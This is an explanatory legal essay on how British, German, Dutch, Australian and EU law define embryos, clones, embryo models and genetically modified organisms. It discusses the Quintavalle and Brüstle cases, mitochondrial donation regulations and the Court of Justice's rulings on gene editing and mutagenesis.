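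The Alliance also argued that if a cloned embryo did count as an embryo, section 3(3)(d) prohibited making one, because Parliament had written that clause to stop cloning by nuclear replacement. All three courts rejected this argument. The clause prohibits replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, and an unfertilised egg is not an embryo. Nuclear transfer was therefore regulated, contrary to the Alliance's first argument, but not prohibited. The HFEA could license it for research, and it granted the first such licence in August 2004.

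### Weighing the Lords' reasoning

The two halves of the judgment are in tension because the Lords read the definition of an embryo according to its purpose but read the ban on replacing nuclei literally. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, a hostile commentary, objects that Parliament already knew about cloning in 1990 and had made it a crime, so the Act could only reasonably be read as banning it.

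To read a statute purposively, a judge has to find the purpose in the Act. The 1990 Act's purpose of bringing every laboratory embryo under a regulator was much clearer than any purpose of prohibiting every form of cloning. The Act did not ban embryo splitting, for example. A judge can also treat "where fertilisation is complete" as a remark about timing and still have a workable definition of an embryo, but bringing nuclear transfer within section 3(3)(d) would have meant replacing the word "embryo" with "egg" in a clause that carries a ten-year sentence.

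More troubling, the Lords' reasoning comes close to the gap-filling that Lord Wilberforce ruled out. In his remark about what Parliament would have done, Lord Phillips answered the question that judges are not supposed to ask. Lord Bingham avoided that question by relying on the Act's words "live human embryo". But he also reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, because it did not know they were possible. Biologists already knew they were possible in animals. They had produced frog embryos from emptied, unfertilised eggs since 1952, and in 1986 Steen Willadsen used such eggs to clone sheep from the cells of sheep embryos. However, nobody had cloned an adult mammal by 1990.

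Adcock and Beyleveld think that the Lords reached the right result but for the wrong reasons. They would keep section 1(1) as a true definition and hold that, for the purposes of this Act, nuclear transfer *is* fertilisation, since it produces what the Act protects. The emptied egg and the body cell's nucleus would then count as gametes, the legal term for eggs and sperm. This reading sounds perverse, but it lets two of the Act's rules work for cloned embryos. The Act required written consent from the people who provided gametes, and it counted its fourteen-day limit on keeping embryos from the day "when the gametes are mixed". Neither rule works if nuclear transfer involves no gametes.

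Adcock and Beyleveld go too far when they conclude that the Lords' reading left no time limit at all. The 1990 Act also prohibited keeping an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, the first visible sign of the body's axis, and that prohibition did not mention gametes. Their proposal to treat nuclear transfer as fertilisation is also hard to reconcile with the 2001 Act, which Parliament passed to stop cloning. That Act made it a crime to implant an embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation". If nuclear transfer were fertilisation there too, the Act would not have prohibited implanting cloned embryos. "Fertilisation" would therefore have to include nuclear transfer in the 1990 Act and exclude it in the 2001 Act, although the two are closely related. Adcock and Beyleveld could defend that result, because on their theory each Act's purpose settles its meaning, but a scientist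 trying to obey both Acts would have found it baffling.

That scientist's position matters because the 1990 Act is partly a criminal statute. Lord Bingham wrote in a 2005 case on public nuisance, *R v Rimmington*, that nobody should be punished under a law unless it is clear enough for them to know beforehand what it forbids. Suppose that in December 2001 a researcher read the High Court's ruling and made cloned embryos without a licence. English courts generally treat a later ruling as stating what the law was all along, so the January 2002 ruling would mean that she had committed a crime, though she could hardly be blamed for reading the definition as a High Court judge had. A prosecution would have been unlikely, and a court might have stopped it as unfair.

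Two facts made the problem less serious in practice. The case was a judicial review, in which a court decides whether public authorities have understood the law correctly, so nobody was on trial. Embryo researchers in Britain also deal constantly with a regulator, which had told them since 1998 that they needed a licence. Neither fact would help a defendant under a criminal ban such as Iowa's, which no agency administers through licences.

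A purposive reading would not easily repair Iowa's definition either, because it names only nuclear transfer. A judge who extended it to cover a child made from reprogrammed cells would be creating a new offence. The same difficulty arises whenever a legislature gives a closed list, because anything missing may have been left out on purpose. Lists of exemptions raise the reverse question. In 2018, the European Court of Justice had to decide whether an old exemption for mutagenesis extended to gene editing.

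### The 2008 definition and "permitted" embryos

The Lords' ruling left doubt about whether the Act covered human-animal hybrid embryos. By 2007 British scientists wanted to put human nuclei into animal eggs, which are far easier to obtain than human ones. The Science and Technology Committee's *Fifth Report* found that the Act did not address the resulting embryos, although it prohibited mixing human and animal gametes. If such an embryo was not human, the Lords' purposive reading would not bring it under the Act, because that reading relied on the words "live human embryo".

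Parliament amended the Act in 2008. Section 1(1) now defines an embryo as "a live human embryo" and no longer makes fertilisation a condition. It also covers an egg undergoing any process "capable of resulting in an embryo". Embryos that combine human and animal material became a separate category with their own rules. The fourteen-day limit now runs from the day the process of creating the embryo began, and the consent rules extend to people whose body cells are used. These changes closed the gaps Adcock and Beyleveld identified. The definition still does not explain what an embryo is, which matters for embryo models.

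Parliament kept a definition by technique for implantation. Section 3(2) prohibits placing in a woman any embryo other than a "permitted embryo", which section 3ZA defines as one created by fertilising an egg from a woman's ovaries with sperm from a man's testes. The definition also requires that the DNA of the egg, the sperm and the embryo's cells has not been altered, and that no cell has been added to the embryo except by division of its own cells. Parliament repealed the 2001 Act from 1 October 2009 because this rule made it unnecessary.

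| What a clinic wants to implant | Permitted under section 3ZA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IVF embryo | Yes | Meets every condition |
| Embryo made by nuclear transfer | No | No sperm fertilised the egg |
| Host embryo injected with reprogrammed cells | No | Someone added cells to it |
| Embryo from an egg grown from stem cells | No | The egg did not come from ovaries |
| Gene-edited IVF embryo | No | Someone altered its DNA |
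| Half of a split IVF embryo | Probably | It comes from fertilisation, with unaltered DNA |

The amended Act therefore uses a broad definition of an embryo, based on what it is, to determine who needs a licence, and a narrower one, based on how it was made, to determine which embryos may be implanted. A scientist who invents a new way of making embryos cannot use it in a clinic until Parliament changes the law. The narrower definition does not rule out embryo splitting, because that method starts with a permitted embryo, so the HFEA has to keep clinics from using it.

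### Mitochondrial donation

A rule that prohibits everything unlisted will also prohibit useful treatments, and Parliament could already foresee one. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Doctors hoped to prevent this by combining the mother's nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, but the resulting egg or embryo would have altered DNA, so the rule would prohibit it.

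Section 3ZA(5) allows regulations to treat such an egg or embryo as permitted if it has undergone, in prescribed circumstances, a prescribed process "designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease". The power is limited by both technique and purpose, so a minister could not use it to permit reproductive cloning, or gene editing to prevent some other disease.

The government used the power in 2015, after the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128. Pattinson and Kind note that Britain was the first country to legislate for the treatment. The regulations describe two procedures step by step. In maternal spindle transfer, a technician moves the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor egg whose own nuclear DNA has been removed, and then fertilises that egg. In pronuclear transfer, the technician fertilises both eggs first and then moves the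 pronuclei, the packets of DNA from egg and sperm that have not yet merged. The HFEA must also decide, for each woman, that her eggs carry a particular risk of faulty mitochondria and that a child who inherited the fault would face a significant risk of serious disease.

Pronuclear transfer closely resembles what section 3(3)(d) prohibited in 1990, because it replaces the nuclear material in a fertilised egg. The 2008 Act had removed that clause. Had it remained, a ban written to stop cloning would have obstructed a treatment that does not produce a copy of anyone. The HFEA approved the first application to treat patients in 2017, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children after pronuclear transfer.

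The regulations permit only the two procedures they list. By the time Parliament approved them, researchers had proposed another, polar body transfer, which takes the mother's nuclear DNA from a small cell that the egg discards as it matures. It has the same purpose as the other two and might carry over fewer faulty mitochondria. A clinic could not expect a court to add it, as the Lords had added nuclear transfer to the 1990 Act, because Parliament had required a "prescribed process" and ministers had prescribed only the two listed procedures.

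## Embryo and cloning laws that define by result

Instead of listing procedures, lawmakers can define a clone by its genes, or an embryo by what it could become. A laboratory cannot avoid such a definition just by inventing a new method. But someone has to decide how alike two sets of genes must be, or whether a cluster of cells in a dish could ever become a person.

### Definitions by genetic identity

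In 2002, a panel of the US National Research Council defined reproductive cloning as deliberately producing genetically identical individuals by any method. Techniques "not yet developed" would count if they produced identical individuals, at least one of them an embryo destined for implantation and birth. Unlike the state statutes that name nuclear transfer, this definition covers a child grown from reprogrammed cells. It also covers splitting an IVF embryo. But the panel was not drafting a criminal law, and it acknowledged that people use "clone" both for individuals who share all their DNA and for those who share only nuclear DNA.

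The Council of Europe is an organisation of states separate from the European Union. Its treaty, the *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), prohibits any intervention meant to produce a "human being" who is "genetically identical" to another, alive or dead. Two people are identical for this purpose if they share "the same nuclear gene set". According to the *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998), the word "nuclear" means that differences in mitochondrial genes do not matter. The drafters also allowed for mutations that arise during development, because even natural identical twins may not match in every gene. They did not settle how many deliberate edits would be enough for a copy to no longer count as genetically identical.

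The drafters also left each country to define "human being", which is partly why they could agree on the meaning of "identical". The protocol prohibits making a cloned embryo for research only in countries whose definition includes embryos. If a country counts only people who have been born, as the Netherlands declared when it signed, the protocol prohibits only making a cloned child.

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for artificially causing a human embryo to develop "with the same genetic information" as another embryo, a fetus, or a living or dead person, and has no such clause about the nucleus. Lawmakers evidently had nuclear transfer in mind, since it was the only way anyone then envisaged of copying an adult. Yet the wording fits nuclear transfer badly, because the egg contributes its own mitochondrial genes.

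After Dolly, the German parliament asked the government whether the Embryo Protection Act needed changing. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht zur Frage eines gesetzgeberischen Handlungsbedarfs beim Embryonenschutzgesetz* (1998) put the genetic difference between a clone and its original at 13 genes out of an estimated 100,000, or 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of the genome. The government argued that the Act requires *gleiche* (equal) information, not *dieselbe* (the very same), and that such a small difference does not stop an embryo from being a copy. According to *Legal regulation of research cloning in Germany*, from DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, many legal authors agree, but others take *gleiche* to mean "identical", in which case the ban would not cover most embryos made by nuclear transfer.

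The National Research Council explained that a clone also shares the donor's mitochondrial DNA if the egg comes from the donor or the donor's mother. The strict reading would therefore, oddly, make it a crime to clone a woman with her own egg but not with a stranger's.

German judges are less free to avoid such results than the House of Lords was. The constitution forbids them to extend a crime beyond the possible meaning of its words, even when the law's purpose would justify it. *Gleich* can mean what the government said it means, so a prosecutor would probably win that argument. It is harder to say whether a clone is an "embryo". The Act provides that a fertilised egg "already" counts as an embryo once the nuclei of egg and sperm have fused. The government read this as fixing the earliest moment of protection without excluding embryos made in other ways, much as Lord Bingham later read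 the British definition. The government still thought an amendment was needed for certainty, and suggested protecting any human egg from the moment it becomes able to divide.

An embryo grown entirely from a man's reprogrammed skin cells would carry his mitochondrial DNA as well as his nuclear DNA, so it would plainly have the same genetic information as he does. But it would fall outside even the amended definition that the government suggested, because no egg would have been used.

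### Definitions by developmental potential

Dutch drafters dropped a definition based on technique before the Embryo Act became law. According to the government's memorandum in the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Embryowet naar aanleiding van de derde wetsevaluatie* (2025), a bill to revise the Act, a draft from the 1990s described an embryo as the result of the fusion of human gametes. Nuclear transfer made that wording obsolete. The Act that took effect in 2002 instead defines an embryo as a cell, or a connected group of cells, with the capacity to grow into a human being.

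According to the NHMRC's *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023), Australia's Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002 covers embryos created by fertilisation or by "any other process that initiates organised development". An embryo created by another process must have a human genome and the potential to develop at least until the primitive streak appears, in about the third week. This requirement is much lower than the Dutch one, so a structure that could reach the third week but never be born can be an embryo in Australia but arguably not in the Netherlands.

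The EU Court of Justice has applied both a low and a high requirement for what counts as a human embryo. A 1998 EU directive bars patents on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos but does not define "embryo". In *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011), Greenpeace challenged the neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle's German patent on nerve-cell precursors made from embryonic stem cells. The court held that a fertilised egg is an embryo, and so is an unfertilised egg that has received the nucleus of a mature cell or that a scientist has stimulated to divide without sperm. It said that each is "capable of commencing the process of development of a human being".

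Eggs stimulated without sperm start to develop but cannot finish, because some genes work only when inherited from the father, and without them the placenta and other supporting tissues do not form properly. In *International Stem Cell Corporation* (2014), a company seeking British patents on cells from such eggs argued that starting to develop was not enough to make an egg an embryo. It had amended its applications to exclude any further genetic manipulation that might allow the eggs to finish developing. The court agreed that an unfertilised egg is an embryo only if it has the "inherent capacity of developing into a human being", and left the British court to decide, on current science, whether these eggs have it. An egg that had counted as an embryo in 2011 could now fall outside the definition, because the judges had new evidence about its development and defined an embryo by what it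 could become.

### Embryos without eggs or sperm

In 2002 the National Research Council had good reason to think that nobody could make an embryo from stem cells alone. Its panel reported that when researchers put clumps of mouse stem cells into the outer shell of an early embryo, they never obtained "anything remotely resembling a postimplantation embryo".

Scientists have since learned to supply the missing cell types. An early embryo contains separate types of cell that will form the body, the yolk sac and most of the placenta. To make an embryo model, researchers turn stem cells into all or some of these types using chemical signals or sometimes added genes. They then bring the cells together in small wells, where the cells sort themselves into layers.

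In March 2021 José Polo's laboratory at Monash University in Australia reported that partly reprogrammed adult skin cells had formed hollow balls resembling a blastocyst, an embryo five to seven days old. It called them iBlastoids. Jun Wu's group in Texas reported similar structures made from existing stem-cell lines at the same time. Such models are now generally called blastoids. Later that year Nicolas Rivron's group in Vienna formed blastoids in more than 70 per cent of attempts and showed that, in a dish, they could attach to cells from the lining of the womb.

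In August 2022 the laboratories of Jacob Hanna in Israel and Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Britain and the United States reported mouse models that had developed further, to the equivalent of an embryo of eight and a half days, with the beginnings of a brain and a beating heart. Fewer than one in a hundred of Hanna's attempts reached that stage. In 2023 both groups published models of the human embryo after implantation. Hanna's model, grown from genetically unmodified stem cells, resembled an embryo of about fourteen days and produced the hormone that pregnancy tests detect.

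### How Australia classified iBlastoids

Polo's laboratory contacted the Australian regulator on 29 June 2020, after realising what it had made, and agreed in July to stop the work until the regulator had decided. In October the Embryo Research Licensing Committee, part of the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), concluded that iBlastoids were human embryos under the 2002 Act and that making them required a licence. The committee issued one in October 2022.

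NHMRC guidance explains that the iBlastoid was classified this way because it had a cluster of cells like those that form the body and yolk sac, a cavity, and an outer layer like the one that forms the placenta. In 2023 the committee reached the opposite conclusion about a gastruloid, a model that Naomi Moris and colleagues had described in 2020. The gastruloid resembles an embryo just after implantation but lacks some of the supporting tissues.

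The gastruloid is nevertheless the more advanced structure in the respect the statute names, because it has the three layers of cells that an embryo forms only after the primitive streak appears. The committee excluded it by reasoning that "organised development of a biological entity" requires an "intact conceptus", able to form every part of an embryo, including the placenta. The statutory definition does not mention an intact conceptus. The committee defends its reading partly by arguing that it allows useful research with no prospect of sentience. That policy is sensible, but a reader of the Act could not have predicted it.

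Licensing records do not support the view of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, that Australia's interpretation has "effectively halted" research on embryo models there. The NHMRC (2026) told the Australian parliament that Monash had made 37,017 iBlastoids and similar blastoids under its licence by the end of February 2026, and could make up to 117,010. However, only one of the four active licences covered embryo models, and the wait for it could have discouraged others.

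The same parliamentary report classifies iBlastoids as "human embryo clones" as well as embryos, because each is a genetic copy of the person who supplied the skin cells. Australian law bans cloning for reproduction, so this genetic definition makes it illegal to use an iBlastoid to start a pregnancy.

### The experiment that nobody may perform

The committee had to judge a potential that nobody had observed. The scientists wrote in their article on iBlastoids, quoted by BioEdge, that the structures' potential to model the primitive streak and later stages "remains to be determined".

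The decisive test of whether an embryo model could become a person would be to put it in a womb, but the law or professional rules forbid this because it might succeed. An AI developer, by contrast, can at least test a finished model before releasing it. Australia's lower requirement is also difficult to test. A laboratory could grow a structure and watch for signs of the primitive streak, but if the structure turned out to be an embryo, the laboratory would have needed a licence to make it and could not lawfully have grown it past the fourteen-day stage.

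Regulators therefore judge a structure by how closely it resembles an embryo in its cell types, active genes and cell arrangement. Laboratories can check all of this lawfully, but a structure may have every expected cell type and still be unable to develop. Regulators have to decide how much resemblance is enough, and the answer can change as measurements improve.

Days in culture are easier to check than developmental stage, but they mean less for an embryo model than for an embryo. When stem cells first form an organised structure, it may already resemble an embryo of about six days, so a 14-day limit counted from then would allow development to the equivalent of nearly three weeks. Australia's committee now looks at the stage the structure has reached. A voluntary British code of practice, published in 2024, has no fixed limit because models grow at different rates and can skip stages,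 according to PET's *First dedicated guidance for embryo model research published by experts*. Reviewers set a limit for each project. These rules restrict how far a model may develop but do not establish whether it is an embryo.

Animal experiments come closest to the forbidden test. In April 2023, researchers in China reported transferring monkey blastoids to eight females. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, but no fetus formed. This suggests that blastoids could not then develop to birth, though eight transfers are too few to rule it out. If a regulator had seen only the first eight of the 277 attempts behind Dolly, they would have concluded that nuclear transfer did not work. Even a monkey birth would leave some doubt about whether human blastoids could develop to birth, because monkeys and humans develop differently.

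### The Dutch attempt to keep potential

The Dutch government concedes that the capacity to grow into a human being can no longer be the only criterion, because nobody can test it in an embryo model and it seems to exclude even a fertilised egg with a defect that will prevent birth. The bill therefore automatically treats the fusion of an egg and sperm produced in the body as an embryo. Anything else with a human nuclear genome is an embryo if it could reasonably be expected to form the same functions essential for further development, were it to develop through gastrulation. Gastrulation begins around day fourteen, when the three layers of cells start to form. Researchers would look for the forerunners of the heart, brain and placenta. The memorandum cites the gastruloid, which Australia had considered, as an example of a structure outside the definition.

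The government also argues in the memorandum that the potential to develop into a human being should still guide what counts as an embryo, because the Act exists to protect the beginning of human life. On that view, a model that looks like an embryo but lacks this potential has no claim to protection.

The government distinguishes between active and passive potential to answer the objection that reprogramming gives every skin cell some potential to become a person. An embryo develops by itself in a suitable environment, whereas a scientist must first turn a skin cell into something else. This distinction works for skin cells but is less clear for an embryo model that develops only because a laboratory keeps adjusting its conditions. An IVF embryo also needs a culture medium and then a womb, so a regulator must decide at what point a laboratory is constructing an embryo rather than supporting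 its development.

The government answers the complaint that nobody can test potential by saying that the definition applies to types of structure. If a type can be expected to form the essential functions, every structure of that type counts, including one that fails to form them. No one has to grow a structure to gastrulation, because reviewers can judge it from how it was made and how it develops while it survives. This is a reasonable way to apply an untestable criterion, but reviewers would be comparing the model with a stage of embryo development that the law does not allow anyone to observe in a dish.

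The time limit in the definition also makes evasion harder. Without it, a laboratory might disable a gene needed late in pregnancy and argue that its structure could never become a person. Under the bill, the structure would still count as an embryo because it would develop normally through gastrulation. A laboratory could still avoid the definition by preventing the brain or heart from starting to form. The government accepts this because it does not regard such a structure as an embryo. It would regulate the structure mainly through a separate law on bodily material.

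The bill defines embryos by result but regulates research on them partly by technique. Dutch law forbids making embryos for research, so scientists may use only those left over from fertility treatment. Embryo models are never left over from treatment, so the new definition alone would have banned every complete one. The bill exempts embryos made from stem cells from this ban. It also subtracts their estimated age at formation from the fourteen-day limit. If a structure resembles a six-day embryo when it first organises itself, researchers may keep it for eight more days.

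In questions published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, members of the NSC party objected that the definition would not regulate the new embryo-like structures. In April 2026 Bikker and Van Dijk, two members of the lower house, proposed an amendment that would have removed the exemption. The version that went to the senate in June, in the Eerste Kamer's bill of the same title (2026), kept the exemption. A senate committee sent the government further questions in July.

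### Treating models separately

Other bodies prefer not to decide whether a model is an embryo. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, used to distinguish models of the whole embryo from partial ones and required stricter review for the former. This distinction resembles the one that Australia and the Netherlands rely on. PET's *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended* reports that the society recommended a revised definition and wider oversight in 2025. The society dropped the distinction, called for some oversight of every three-dimensional model, and ruled out transferring a model to a human or animal womb. A professional body can use so broad a definition because for most research the consequence is a review, whereas a statute might make the same work a crime.

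In Britain, the HFEA has stated that "embryo models are not human embryos in the current law". The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to confirm this, to prohibit implanting models, and to let a regulator first test suitable rules on a small scale. Cave, who chaired the council's working group, considers a legal distinction between models and embryos essential (*Next steps for the regulation of stem cell-based embryo models*, 2025). The council would also prohibit models with a capacity for pain or awareness, according to PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*. That prohibition would depend on a model's present capacities, so it would apply even to one that could never be born. In July 2025 the health minister Merron told Parliament that the government had not formally assessed how to regulate embryo models.

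| Law or proposal | Embryo from nuclear transfer | Blastoid | Gastruloid without placental tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1990 | Embryo, in the government's view | Unclear, as no egg takes part | Probably not an embryo |
| Netherlands, 2002 | Embryo | Unclear | Not an embryo |
| Netherlands, 2026 bill | Embryo | Embryo if it can be expected to form the essential functions | Not an embryo |
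| Australia, 2002 | Embryo | Embryo, in the regulator's view | Not an embryo, in the regulator's view |
| Britain, as amended in 2008 | Embryo | Not an embryo, in the regulator's view | Not an embryo, in the regulator's view |

A court might reject the British position. In 1998 the HFEA was just as sure that the 1990 Act covered nuclear transfer, and a High Court judge disagreed in 2001. The position also leaves a gap in the ban on implantation. The HFEA maintains that the law does not allow clinics to use models in treatment, but section 3(2) prohibits placing in a woman any *embryo* other than a permitted one, which does not clearly apply to a model if a model is not an embryo. The Illinois ban avoids this gap because it does not depend on the word "embryo".

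## European GMO law: a process definition with listed exemptions

In the Quintavalle case, British judges read an old definition broadly enough to cover a new cloning method. The European Union's legal definition of a genetically modified organism (GMO), by contrast, already covered almost any deliberate change to a plant's genes. Breeders who edited genes therefore needed an exemption, and legislators had written the only plausible one before anyone bred crops by gene editing.

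The EU regulates the release of GMOs under Directive 2001/18, which replaced a similarly structured directive from 1990. Anyone who wants to release a GMO in Europe, whether in a field trial or as a product, must first get an authorisation based on an assessment of the risks to health and the environment. GMOs on the market must also be labelled, traceable and monitored.

### How the Directive sorts techniques

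Article 2(2) defines a GMO as any non-human organism whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally" through mating or natural recombination. Two annexes divide techniques into three groups. *Judgment of the Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) reproduces the lists.

| Where the technique appears | Examples | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I A, part 1 | Inserting recombinant DNA; injecting genetic material prepared outside the organism | The organism is a GMO and needs authorisation |
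| Annex I A, part 2 | In vitro fertilisation; natural gene transfer between bacteria; multiplying a plant's sets of chromosomes | The organism is not a GMO |
| Annex I B | Mutagenesis; fusing cells of plants that breeders could cross | The organism is a GMO, but the Directive does not apply to it |

The first list is open, since it begins with "inter alia", and the second is exhaustive. A new method that fits the general definition therefore produces GMOs and is regulated unless Annex I B exempts it. The exemption applies only if the technique involves neither GMOs made by techniques outside Annex I B nor "recombinant nucleic acid molecules", which are DNA or RNA that a laboratory has assembled from separate pieces.

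EU law defines plants bred with radiation or chemicals as GMOs but exempts them from all its GMO rules. Van der Meer, Angenon and colleagues (2021), some of whom helped negotiate the directives, explain how this happened in *The Status under EU Law of Organisms Developed through Novel Genomic Techniques*. Late in the talks on the 1990 text, negotiators realised that their definition would cover these crops, because radiation and chemicals cause far more mutations at once than nature does. Nobody wanted to regulate crops with such a long safety record. Some governments proposed leaving them out of the definition, but others, with the European Commission, preferred to keep the definition intact and add an exemption.

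### Process alone, or process and result

Suppose a breeder edits one letter of a wheat plant's DNA, making a change that sometimes also arises by chance in wheat fields. Whether the edited plant is a GMO under Article 2(2) depends on whether "in a way that does not occur naturally" describes how the DNA was altered or the resulting change.

A legal opinion published by Testbiotech (2018), a German group critical of genetic engineering, takes the first view. It describes the Directive as "process-oriented", concerned with the method used to alter an organism rather than the organism as such. On this view, the definition depends only on technique, and the edited wheat is a GMO.

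Van der Meer and colleagues argue that an organism is a GMO only if it meets two tests, one for the technique and one for the genetic result. They point out that the annex listing the techniques also refers to "new combinations of genetic material" and to hosts in which the inserted material does "not naturally occur", which would be unnecessary if using the technique were enough. The Commission's memorandum on its 1988 proposal for the original directive said that the annex would clarify which techniques "can" make an organism genetically modified. Van der Meer and colleagues also argue that a risk assessment compares a GMO's new characteristics with those of an ordinary plant, so there would be nothing to assess if the two were the same. On their reading, the wheat is not a GMO, but a plant edited to contain an entirely new working gene is.

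They also rely on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in modified organisms to which the EU belongs. Its definition has two parts: the organism must possess "a novel combination of genetic material" and must have been obtained through modern biotechnology. The Commission has called this definition and the EU's "largely consistent". But the treaty is weaker support than it first appears, because van der Meer and colleagues also report that legislators did not adopt a suggestion, made during the revision of the EU directive, to align its definition explicitly with the Protocol's.

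The 2018 judgment better supports the process reading. The Court found that mutations are alterations of genetic material, and that the techniques in the case alter it unnaturally because some use chemicals or radiation and others use genetic engineering. It did not consider whether the resulting mutations could have arisen by chance. The commentary *Confédération Paysanne and Others v. Premier Ministre and Ministre De L'Agriculture* (2019) concludes that the EU's GMO rules now govern genome-edited organisms "without exception". Van der Meer and colleagues reply that the Court was asked about mutagenesis and its exemption, and never ruled on whether every small edit counts as mutagenesis in the Directive's sense. Their point about what the Court decided is fair, but a breeder who relied on it would have taken a considerable risk.

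### The French case

The case began in March 2015, when Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight associations challenged a French rule before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The rule did not count mutagenesis as genetic modification. The groups also wanted a ban on herbicide-tolerant rapeseed bred by mutagenesis. They feared that the tolerance gene would spread to weeds, that farmers would spray more herbicides and more kinds of them, and that the newer methods would cause unintended mutations elsewhere in the plant. The French government answered that the alleged risks came from how farmers grew the crops, and that mutations made by gene editing resembled spontaneous ones.

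The Conseil d'État asked the EU Court of Justice whether the exemption covered all mutagenesis or only the random methods that existed before the Directive. According to EU Law Analysis (2018), a legal blog, breeders in 2001 induced mutations mainly with ionising radiation and mutagenic chemicals.

Advocate General Michal Bobek, who gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled, favoured a broad exemption, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-528/16* (2018). He reasoned that the general category "mutagenesis" includes whatever people understand by the word when a case arises, including new methods. The only limit he accepted was the condition about recombinant nucleic acids. Courthouse News quotes him objecting to legal terms being "frozen" in the circumstances of their enactment and calling the applicants' request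 a "judicial redrafting" of the Directive.

Bobek's approach resembles Lord Steyn's view that statutes are "always speaking". In Britain that principle extended a licensing scheme to a new technique, whereas Bobek's approach would have extended an exemption from licensing in European GMO law.

Bobek's reading would not have exempted every edited plant. *Detection of food and feed plant products obtained by targeted mutagenesis* (European Network of GMO Laboratories, 2023) describes several ways of getting the DNA-cutting enzyme into a plant cell. A laboratory can use recombinant DNA, inserting a gene for the enzyme into the plant's DNA and removing it later by crossing. It can also deliver the enzyme directly as a protein, which need not leave any recombinant DNA in the cell. Two plants with the same final DNA could therefore have had different legal status under his reading too.

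### How the Court used recital 17

The Court disagreed with Bobek in July 2018. It started from the principle that judges should read exemptions strictly. It said the word "mutagenesis" alone did not show which methods legislators had meant to exempt, so it looked to the Directive's context and purpose.

Under recital 17, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Directive, the law should not apply to certain techniques with a history of conventional use "in a number of applications" and "a long safety record". The Court read the exemption in that context and limited it to techniques that met those conditions. Gene editing did not qualify because it had appeared, or had mostly developed, after 2001.

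In considering the Directive's purpose, the Court relied on the precautionary principle, which the Directive cites repeatedly and which allows public authorities to act against a serious risk before science has established it. The Court reasoned that the new methods might pose risks similar to those of transgenesis, because editing could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and could produce new varieties "at a rate and in quantities quite unlike" those from random mutagenesis. Living organisms can also spread across borders, sometimes irreversibly. The Court concluded that exempting all mutagenesis would undermine the protection the Directive was meant to give.

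The Directive exempts mutagenesis by name, but the ruling limited that exemption to older methods. It is less clear whether the cut-off is permanently fixed at 2001. The Court's reasoning refers to methods developed since the Directive, but its formal answer gives no date and mentions only conventional use and a long safety record. The law firm Bristows asked in *Are organisms that are the product of mutagenesis subject to the GMO* whether newer methods might become exempt as their safety records grow. Even if they can, breeders would have to build up that record under the full authorisation rules or outside Europe.

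The Court added that member states may set their own rules for the exempt plants, provided they respect other EU law, such as the free movement of goods. France could in principle have applied GMO rules to herbicide-tolerant rapeseed bred with radiation.

### Old mutagens on cells in a dish

Bobek had warned that a 2001 cut-off would be hard to apply. For example, he asked what would happen to a technique that existed in 2001 but was slightly modified in 2005. The Court faced a version of that problem within five years.

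In random mutagenesis, breeders apply radiation or chemicals to a whole plant or its parts (in vivo), or to plant cells in a dish, from which they grow whole plants (in vitro). In 2020 the Conseil d'État decided that random mutagenesis in vitro was too recent to be exempt. The French authorities did not carry out its decision, partly because the Commission opposed separate rules for in vivo and in vitro mutagenesis. The applicants returned to court to seek a financial penalty, and the Conseil d'État sent another question to the EU Court of Justice.

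The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), a press release on Case C-688/21, sets out the resulting test. A modified version of an old method loses the exemption if its new features are likely to cause genetic changes that differ from the old method's in kind or in "the rate at which they occur". The Court reasoned that the exemption would have almost no use if every adjustment brought a method under the Directive. Growing cells in a dish (in vitro) does not in itself disqualify a method, partly because the Directive does not cover other techniques that can involve such cultures. Random mutagenesis in vitro is therefore exempt when it uses a method with a long safety record in whole plants.

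The 2023 test makes results relevant again under a law that classifies plants by technique. A court or regulator must now compare the genetic changes that two methods tend to cause, but it still judges the method as a whole rather than the particular plant. A breeder therefore cannot obtain an exemption by showing that one edited plant has an ordinary mutation.

Tade Spranger, a law professor, welcomed the judgment in an opinion for Germany's nature conservation agency, *Ad hoc expert opinion on the judgment of the European Court* (Spranger 2023). He argues that if even established methods may need a risk assessment when someone uses them in a new way, methods with no history of safe use certainly do. He also argues that the two judgments rest on the precautionary principle in the EU treaties, and so set limits that even a revised directive could hardly exceed. This second claim goes too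 far, because both judgments interpret the existing Directive. In the first case the Conseil d'État had also asked whether a blanket exemption would violate the treaty principle, and the Court found no need to answer. The question became practical when the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which sets separate rules for some edited plants.

### Was the Court right?

Bobek's reading fits the wording better. Annex I B exempts "mutagenesis" without qualification, and a recital normally explains a law's provisions instead of adding conditions to them. Recital 17 can easily be read as explaining why legislators chose the techniques in the annex. The exemption is also older than the recital, which first appeared in 2001. Han Somsen, a legal scholar quoted by van der Meer and colleagues, called it "rather bold" to say that the annex cannot exempt new methods when its literal meaning suggests that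 it does.

The negotiating history supports the Court's reading of the exemption. Van der Meer and colleagues report that the negotiators of the 1990 exemption discussed only radiation and chemicals. They accept the ruling as consistent with those talks, although several of the researchers work in plant biotechnology and want clearer rules for edited crops.

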